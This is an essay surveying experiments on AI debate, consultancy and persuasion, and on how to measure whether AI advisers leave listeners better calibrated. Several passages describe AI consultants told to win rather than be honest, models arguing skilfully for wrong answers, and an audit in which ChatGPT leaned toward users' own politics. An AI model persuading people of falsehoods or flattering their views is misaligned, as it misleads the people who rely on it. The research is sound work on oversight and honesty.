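In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, about 0.023 of debate's improvement came from more right answers and about 0.018 from better-calibrated confidence. Consultancy worsened the score by 0.069, of which 0.066 came from worse calibration. It made many people surer of wrong answers but hardly changed how often they were right, so a count of right answers would not show most of this harm. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and by 10 in debate.

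Some judges reported less than 40% confidence in their own answer to a question with two options. That can't be read as a probability, because they should then have picked the other option. Part of each Brier score therefore reflects how people interpreted the confidence slider. The judges used the same slider before and after, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

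### Why the consultant is not an honest adviser

The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. They also told it in its prompt that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". An honest adviser would argue for whichever answer it believed, and would usually be right if it knew the subject.

Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who argued the right side and those who argued the wrong side, so we can estimate what effect a better adviser would have had. The table gives the share of judges who were right after the conversation. Before it, about 61% to 62% were right, whichever side the consultant argued.

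| The consultant argued for | Judges who began right | Judges who began wrong | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 49% | 19% | 37% |

A consultant with the right answer raised judges' accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and one with the wrong answer lowered it by about 24. If judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, they would have matched debate's final accuracy of 70.1%, and an adviser with a better record would have beaten it. The comparison between debate and consultancy therefore shows that two speakers are better than one whose side was decided by a coin flip, but not that they are better than one good speaker.

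The judges also did the two formats under different conditions. All 68 did consultancies first. The researchers then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well to judge debates. These judges were no better calibrated when they began the debates, and hardly more accurate, so the selection probably does not explain the whole difference. But careful, practised listeners may get more out of any argument.

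Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptical judges' accuracy from 59% to 64%. Debate was clearly better than consultancy only for the mainstream group, because the 5-point difference among the sceptics could be due to chance.

Debate also led 13% of the judges who began with at least 70% confidence in the right answer to switch to the wrong one, compared with 27% for consultancy. A capable case for the wrong answer can mislead a listener who is already right, but it did so less often when someone was there to rebut it.

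### One claim per person

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of practised judges by giving each person only one claim. It recruited 507 people across several formats, and the claims covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half the participants held a false general belief about their topic that made a particular false statement about it more believable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, or the consultant, in turns of at most 100 words.

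Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain even after correction for multiple tests. After a consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. But the two groups were already ten points apart before hearing any arguments. The debate group's initial 41.3% was worse than chance, and guessing again would have brought it near 50%, so some of its gain is probably a recovery from an unlucky start.

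The final scores differ by about 9 points. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups this small, a difference that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four. The study supports debate, but more weakly than it might seem from one result being significant and the other not.

Carro and colleagues also pooled the judges who had read a debate and compared their accuracy at different levels of confidence. Accuracy was 61% for all answers, 74% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75% for those with at least 85. More confident answers were right more often, so confidence had some resolution, but the most confident judges were on average at least 10 points too sure.

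Group discussion did not make people more accurate after they had read a debate. In groups of two to four, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. A vote among people who had not talked was about as accurate.

The same debates had very different effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. Rahman and colleagues also found that a plain GPT-4o judge agreed with the human judge's verdict after 68% of debates and 52% of consultancies, where chance would give about 50%. Giving the model a description of the judge's background and beliefs raised agreement in consultancies to 65%. A developer who used simulated listeners to choose between formats could easily choose the wrong one.

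### Stories that the judge could not read

In earlier experiments, the debaters could read a short science fiction story that the judge could not. The judge had to answer a question about the story, and the debaters could show short quotations that the system had checked against the text. Because the stories were fictional, the judges had no prior opinions about them and started close to 50%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, including members of a university debating team, to stand in for stronger future AI systems. They also ran both formats with GPT-4. Judges stated a probability in every round and chose when to stop. The researchers ranked the judges by the log score of their last probability, minus a small penalty for each extra round. In the table, the last column gives the accuracy gain per round, in bits, under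 the log score.

| Format | Sessions | Judges right | Calibration error | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Judges who had listened to GPT-4 were right about four times in five but had gained almost nothing by the log score. Overconfidence could explain this. A judge who says 95% every time and is right 78% of the time has an expected log score of 0.78 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.22 × log₂ 0.05, or about −1.01 bits, slightly worse than the −1 from saying 50% every time. Saying 78% every time would raise the score to −0.76. Judges in all four formats were overconfident when they reported 90% or more.

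Debate left judges more accurate than consultancy when people did the arguing, but made no difference when GPT-4 did. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies gave it away. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Today's models argue for falsehoods far more skilfully than GPT-4 did, as the conspiracy experiments showed, so human consultants are probably a better guide to how a current model would perform in that role.

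Michael and colleagues added the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions months after the debates had begun, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The study also had only 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn the model wrote 16 arguments, and the system used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% without any help. Their Brier scores were lower in debate, and if anything they were underconfident. In debates that the judge only read, 94% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right, compared with 74% at the same threshold among the people Carro and colleagues studied.

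Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still in doubt.

Judges were most accurate after debate when they could see verified quotations (84% to 88% when people or optimized models argued). They were less accurate on the COVID-19 claims, where they saw citations they could not follow up (70%), and least accurate where the debaters had no special source to quote (58%). The studies differ in many other ways, including how much the judges already believed, so this ordering is only suggestive. It does fit Khan and colleagues' warning that without checked evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct, and the judge could not tell.

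### What a second speaker adds

The debaters and consultants in these experiments all argued for a fixed verdict. To test the effect of more persuasive speakers, Khan and colleagues varied how many arguments the system chose from and which model wrote them, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because choosing the most convincing argument helped the wrong side more than the right one. In debates, greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from it.

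Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the same pattern in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where they trained a model instead of selecting among its outputs. They rewarded a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, according to how confident a model judge became in its side. Training it in debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training it as a consultant brought no such improvement. Rewarding a speaker for moving a listener toward an assigned side can therefore make the listener more accurate, as long as another speaker earns the same reward for the opposite side.

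In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these two differences with "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a consultant's case for each answer but the consultants never see each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of the benefit seems to come from hearing both cases and less from the rebuttals. But the judge was a model, and the results of Carro and colleagues are a reason not to assume that people would behave the same way.

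If people do, a single speaker could provide much of the benefit of a debate by setting out the best case for each answer. Similarly, the best two-fact message about the bridge for a listener who knew nothing included one fact from each side.

However, these experiments can't show whether debate leads people to a credence between the two verdicts, because every question had a known answer that the judge had to find. In the bridge example, one debater would argue that the bridge will reopen by June and the other that it won't. Neither has any reason to tell the listener that the evidence supports 70%, and a skilful pair might leave her at 50%. An evenly matched debate about a claim that deserves 99% would be even worse, because it would create false balance.

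### A single adviser

Outside the laboratory, most people ask one model and get one answer, so it matters how well they do with an adviser that is usually right. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, told people that a model was correct most of the time but not always. People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 69%, but the model alone reached 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Someone who gave each answer 75% credence would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.19.

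Showing people arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage, presumably because it also talked some of them out of correct answers. Hearing both cases protects people from a bad adviser, such as a random consultant, but helps less when the adviser is good. In a second experiment, people who did their own research online became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

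In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them to a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions. Quiz takers were more accurate and earned more when it argued for right answers, and were less accurate and earned less when it argued for wrong ones. As with Rahman and colleagues' consultants, the effect on accuracy depended on which side the researchers had assigned.

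Forecasting comes closer to the accuracy objective, because the adviser's job is to help and nobody yet knows the answer. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult as they liked. They randomly assigned people to one of three assistants:

- A GPT-4 model with instructions to reason as superforecasters do.
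- The same model with instructions that made it overconfident and inclined to ignore base rates.
- An older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts, as a control.

Two GPT-4 assistants each improved people's forecasts by roughly a quarter compared with the control, even though the researchers had designed one of them to give bad, overconfident advice. When they left out one question with extreme results, the good assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the overconfident one by just under 30%. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so the difference between the assistants is less certain than the benefit of having either.

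An adviser's quality may matter more than this result suggests. People choose what to ask a forecasting assistant and what to take from it, and even a badly calibrated one can supply relevant facts and a rough starting figure. Neither GPT-4 assistant was trying to move anyone to an assigned answer, and the bad one was overconfident, which harms a listener much less than deliberately arguing for the wrong side. With only six questions, the result also depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

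### Told to inform or told to persuade

The most direct evidence on whether a speaker needs to try to persuade comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans. These are separate from the earlier experiments in which models argued both for and against such theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, a model restated it in a sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the sentence again.

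In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, a drop of 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the standard conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
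| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. An AI that aimed to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one that aimed to persuade them. It rebutted their claims with roughly as much evidence and spent much less effort on building rapport. This suggests that a speaker can correct firmly held beliefs without trying to persuade, which is encouraging for the goal of accuracy.

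However, the experiment could detect only large differences. With 127 people in the informing AI group, it could easily have missed a true difference of less than 6 or 7 points (over half of the whole effect). Costello and colleagues estimate that the informing AI did between 3.7 points worse and 4.9 points better than the standard one. Removing the instruction to persuade did not detectably weaken the effect, but it may still have made some difference.

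Their second experiment, with GPT-5.2, tested whether people needed a conversation. A single message tailored to the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. Most of the benefit came without any back-and-forth, much as the judges gained nothing from questioning debaters.

The researchers measured how far people moved away from the theory, so they were scoring a verdict rather than calibration. They did not check how much the evidence justified lowering each belief. The AI that was meant to inform rather than persuade was still instructed to give facts and counterarguments against the theory, so the researchers had already chosen its conclusion.

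### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares an adviser told to leave people as accurate as possible with one told to win, using the same questions and recording people's credences before and after. *Just the Facts* changed the speaker's stated purpose but not the side it argued. The forecasting trial changed the quality of the advice, and neither of its main assistants was trying to win. The debate experiments changed the number of speakers, but all of them were still trying to win.

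A fair test would need a third adviser, one that decides which answer is more likely and then argues for it as persuasively as it can. If the test only compared the accurate adviser with one told to win for a randomly chosen side, the accurate adviser would have two advantages, a better goal and the freedom to choose its own conclusion. Rahman and colleagues' figures for right and wrong consultants suggest that this freedom alone could make a large difference.

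This third adviser, like a speaker paid for moving people toward the truth, would differ from the accurate one mainly on uncertain questions such as the one about the bridge. Nearly all of these experiments used only quiz questions and settled scientific claims, which would give the accurate adviser little chance to show any advantage.

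## Measuring later beliefs in large numbers

Comparing an accurate adviser with one told to win takes longer on uncertain questions than on quiz questions, because researchers cannot score the listeners until events have settled the claims. The study would run roughly like this:

1. In March, the researchers write several hundred claims that events will settle by the summer, such as that the bridge will reopen by June. They fix in advance how they will decide whether each one came true.
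2. Each participant states a credence in one claim.
3. Chance decides whether the participant then discusses that claim with the speaker or chats with a model about something unrelated.
4. The participant states a credence again straight afterwards, and once more some weeks later, while the outcome is still open.
5. Once the outcomes are in, the researchers score all three credences and compare the two groups.

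The unrelated chat shows how much people's answers change when nobody has argued about the claim. Moore and colleagues had control participants rate one proposition but discuss another, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Costello and colleagues left this group out of their 2026 conspiracy experiments because earlier work had found almost no change in it. That is reasonable when participants give the second rating within minutes. Over several weeks, the news can also change people's answers, so the study needs a control group exposed to the same news.

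A third group could spend the same ten minutes with a search engine. This would show whether the speaker adds anything to what people can find out for themselves.

### Asking first, and paying for the answer

Asking people for a credence before a conversation may affect the one they give afterward, because someone who has just typed 90% may defend that number or guess that the researchers hope to see it move. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* asked its policy questions both before and after the conversation, and cites recent methodological work to support doing so. But that study measured views on immigration and schools, and people may feel more committed to a number than to an opinion.

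Researchers can check whether asking for a credence at the start affects later answers by leaving out that question for a random half of the participants. If the later credences of the two halves match, the first question did not affect them. If they differ, researchers can compare the speaker's listeners with the control group using only people who weren't asked at the start, because random assignment made those groups alike. This comparison is less precise because the researchers don't know each person's starting credence.

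Participants also need a reason to report what they believe. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, they could win a $4 bonus, and their Brier score determined the chance of winning. A payment that rose with accuracy would tempt cautious people to answer closer to 50%, because that narrows the gap between the best and worst payouts. With a single fixed prize, participants can affect only their chance of winning, and they have the best chance when they report their honest credence.

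The incentive to report honestly is weak. Suppose the prize is $4, the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score, and a participant believes 70%. Reporting 70% gives a 79% chance of the prize and reporting 90% gives 75%, so the honest report is worth only 16 cents more on average. The same paper cites earlier findings that neither proper scoring rules, such as this one, nor feedback on outcomes improves calibration.

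That experiment paid for accuracy only in the last phase, so comparing one group's first and last phases would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the money. Comparing the three groups with each other avoids this problem because the bonus was the same in all of them. In a study that lasts weeks, payment also encourages people to look the claim up before the follow-up survey. This is another reason to include a control group, since its members have the same motive.

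### Why one outcome says so little

When the confident listener moves from 90% to 70%, her accuracy gain is −0.08 if the bridge reopens and +0.32 if it stays closed. If the claim deserves 70%, these average to the expected gain of 0.04 given earlier.

The conversation improved her belief, but her score will look worse afterwards in seven cases out of ten. The two possible results are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18, which is more than four times the effect.

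Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that a study would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions this takes is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.183}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 165$$

Here an average must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the additional 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of doing so. If a speaker moves listeners from a distance $d$ away to exactly the supported probability $p$, the formula becomes $n \approx 31.4\,p(1-p)/d^2$. The table gives some cases.

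| Listener moves | Claim deserves | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 70% | 70% | 27 |
| From 90% to 70% | 70% | 165 |
| From 80% to 70% | 70% | 660 |
| From 75% to 95% | 95% | 38 |

Halving the size of the correction quadruples the number of questions. Claims that are nearly certain need fewer, because the outcome seldom surprises anyone.

Recruiting more listeners does not remove this noise. If a thousand people discuss the bridge, there is still only one outcome, and when the bridge reopens, everyone who moved from 90% to 70% scores worse. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders covered 16,088 conversations, but on only ten policy stances. If those had been claims about the future, the study would have had ten outcomes. A speaker who correctly moved every listener from 90% to 70% on each claim would have appeared harmful 15% of the time and shown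 exactly no effect another 23% of the time. The 2025 experiments covered 707 issues, which would have been ample.

Listeners do differ, so a study needs some of them on each question. Suppose their scores on a given question vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the speaker's listeners and the control group answer the same questions. For an effect of 0.04, the researchers would need:

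| Listeners per question in each group | Questions | Sessions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 558 | 1,116 |
| 5 | 244 | 2,440 |
| 50 | 173 | 17,300 |

Good questions take work to write and settle, so having a few listeners answer each one is a sensible compromise. The two groups should answer the same questions, so that a surprising outcome affects both. If each group had its own questions, the researchers would need about 825 questions per group, even with unlimited listeners.

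The questions must also be independent, and claims about the same election tend to come true or fail together. If the gains on claims in the same batch of five have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 165 to about 363. Scoring listeners against a panel's forecast would avoid the noise of outcomes but add any bias the panel has.

### What is left after a month

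Most measurements of persistence come from political persuasion. In The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*, David Rand, a senior author of two large studies, says that about half the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The preprint of the British study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, gives a lower one-month figure of 36% to 42% for GPT-4o conversations. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the American study, conversations raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, so about a point or less remained after a month.

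Less of the effect remains after longer periods. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, who had compared AI with human persuaders, asked 2,782 participants to rate the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. They had not preregistered this follow-up.

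Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' belief in a theory of their choice by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. These figures need some caution because the study's public data archive (2024) gained correction data in September 2026, and its description now counts 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original abstract.

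None of these follow-ups scored people's later beliefs against outcomes. The conspiracy study comes closest, because a lasting drop in belief in a false theory is a lasting gain in accuracy. Two smaller studies measured related qualities. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a gain in intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong, had not shrunk after 14 days, though people can become humbler without becoming more accurate. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a shift in moral judgments persisted after two weeks in a sample of about 50 people, but moral judgments have no agreed outcome to score against.

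How long a change in belief lasts and how long a gain in accuracy lasts are different quantities. Suppose a claim deserves 70% credence and a doubtful listener starts at 20%, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.46. An accurate speaker brings her to 70%, and a speaker arguing for "yes" brings her to 95%. The table shows her later credence and expected Brier score in each case, assuming that changes in credence fade as changes in political opinion do.

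| Share of the movement left | After the accurate speaker | After the speaker arguing for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 70%, 0.21 | 95%, 0.27 |
| Half | 45%, 0.27 | 57.5%, 0.23 |
| A third | 37%, 0.32 | 45%, 0.27 |

With one listener, the accurate speaker does better right after the conversation, but the other speaker does better a month later. With the confident listener, who starts at 90%, the accurate speaker does better throughout, though she has less to gain. Averaged over both listeners, the two speakers do about equally well once half of the initial change in belief has faded.

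A developer who rewarded a speaker only for listeners' beliefs a month later would teach it to overshoot, which is another form of the shaded report. It seems safer to use listeners' immediate scores to decide what credence the speaker should aim for, and their later scores to choose the honest explanation that people retain best.

Fading can also be the right response to new evidence. If the contractor goes bankrupt in April, a listener who still holds 70% in May has not taken the bankruptcy into account. Researchers can judge the later credence only by comparing it with the control group's, since both groups could have heard the news. If everyone hears it, both groups end up near 10% and the speaker's effect disappears. The follow-up should therefore come well before the outcome is obvious and ask participants what they have heard.

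Some participants will not come back. In the 2026 follow-up, about 69% of those who had discussed policies returned, at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a person. Drop-out biases the comparison when it depends on the conversation. If people who resent being told that they are too sure leave the study, the results from those who remain will make the speaker look better than it was. In the original sessions, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after the conversation had begun, and in two of the four studies the share differed between groups.

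The researchers handled uneven dropout with Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee. If 95% of one group finishes and 90% of the other, they remove about 5% of the people from the group with more finishers and compare the groups again. They do this twice, once removing the people with the highest ratings and once removing those with the lowest. The true difference for people who would have finished whichever group they were in should lie between the two results. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was above zero in both comparisons.

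Most studies also follow a single conversation, while people talk with these models repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of people who discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. A similar study using claims that later events will prove true or false could show whether accuracy gains accumulate or each conversation only makes up for earlier gains that have faded.

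### Who picks the questions

The average accuracy gain depends on which questions the evaluator chooses. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are trivia on which listeners start at 50% and the speaker knows the answer, so that each yields the full gain of 0.25. The other 20 are contested, and on these the speaker makes listeners less accurate by 0.05. The average gain is still 0.19, so a speaker could score very well while misleading people on every question they care about.

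The experiments have made this choice differently. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, participants chose the theories, so the topics mattered to them, but nearly all the theories were false, and a model that argued against everything would have scored well. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* used economic misconceptions and treated the consensus of academic economists as the correct answer. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people of that consensus but let the model determine what the consensus was. The model therefore helped define the truth it argued for, and an error in its view of the field would have affected every conversation on that topic.

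Moore and colleagues let some participants supply a real decision, which a model turned into a proposition such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role". Such a decision matters a great deal to the person making it, but no event will show whether the proposition was true. A researcher could instead score predictions that the decision depends on, such as whether the person would be earning less a year after leaving.

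Requiring an early answer also narrows the list of claims. Claims that will be settled by events within three months include many about elections, prices and deadlines, but hardly any about the slow effects of a policy or medical treatment. A speaker that does well on the first kind may not do well on the second.

A reasonable protocol would randomly sample questions that people have asked a model, keep those that future events will settle, and publish the list before any conversations begin. The researchers would then report the gain separately for each type of question, and separately for listeners who started close to the probability the evidence supports and those who started far from it.

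### From paid volunteers to ordinary users

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention and shifting views they already hold are both harder than persuading them. The experiments avoid the problem of getting attention by paying people to talk to a chatbot. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, language models cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

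Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Their participants chose to take part, earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes, conditions that are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. In the American, Canadian and Polish voter experiments, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia notes that it is unclear whether the effects would recur in real political environments.

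These objections are weaker for an assistant that people choose to consult, because someone who asks when the bridge will reopen is already paying attention, though she may read the answer for only twenty seconds. The accuracy objective is meant to help the listener who is wrongly 90% sure, but that listener may never ask. Laboratory studies assign such listeners a conversation anyway, so the results probably overstate how much a speaker would help them outside the laboratory.

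Deployed assistants also differ from the models that researchers test. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a field audit in five American states just before the midterm elections. In the audit, 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without knowing the memory setting. With memory on, answers leaned toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Most of the lean came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation.

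The lean is small and the analysis is preliminary. The lean matters here because most audits would miss it entirely, since they send questions to a model through a programming interface, where it knows nothing about the user. An assistant that leans toward what a user already thinks would tend to leave her credences unchanged. The audit measured answers, not beliefs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy users lose.

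A change in belief may also leave behaviour unchanged. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between a combination's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. In its second study, providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for changing behaviour. A study of accuracy could include one decision with a real stake, such as whether to cancel a ferry pass, to test whether listeners with better credences also make better choices.

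### Surveys, simulations and users' logs

| Source of listeners | Cost | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid survey participants | Several pounds per session | Thousands of people | They talk because someone pays them to |
| Simulated listeners | Computing time only | Unlimited | They may not respond as people do |
| Users who consent to share their logs | Low per conversation | Potentially millions of people | Few state a credence, and those who consent may be unusual |

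At £12 an hour and half an hour per session, the design with 244 questions and five listeners in each group would cost about £15,000 in participants' pay, before bonuses and follow-up surveys. An AI developer could afford that once or twice a year, but not for every new version of a model. Simulated listeners can replace people between surveys only as far as their predictions match people's, so each survey should also check how well they match.

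Chatbot logs come closest to ordinary use, and hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week. But logs seldom contain credences, so a developer would have to ask for them, perhaps by showing a small random share of consenting users the same question before and after the answer. Even if only one user in ten thousand replied, 100 million users would supply 10,000 pairs of credences. The developer could also randomly assign users to two versions of the answer to get a comparison group without paying anyone.

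Such a collection would be sensitive because conversations often contain personal details and because a record of which messages changed which people's beliefs can be used to train a model to persuade them of anything. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share transcripts of its persuasion studies with outsiders, and Hackenburg and colleagues, who released only 24 examples, give both reasons. A developer that gathers the same data to make users' beliefs more accurate would have to keep it from anyone, including its own employees, who wanted to train a model to persuade people of a fixed verdict.
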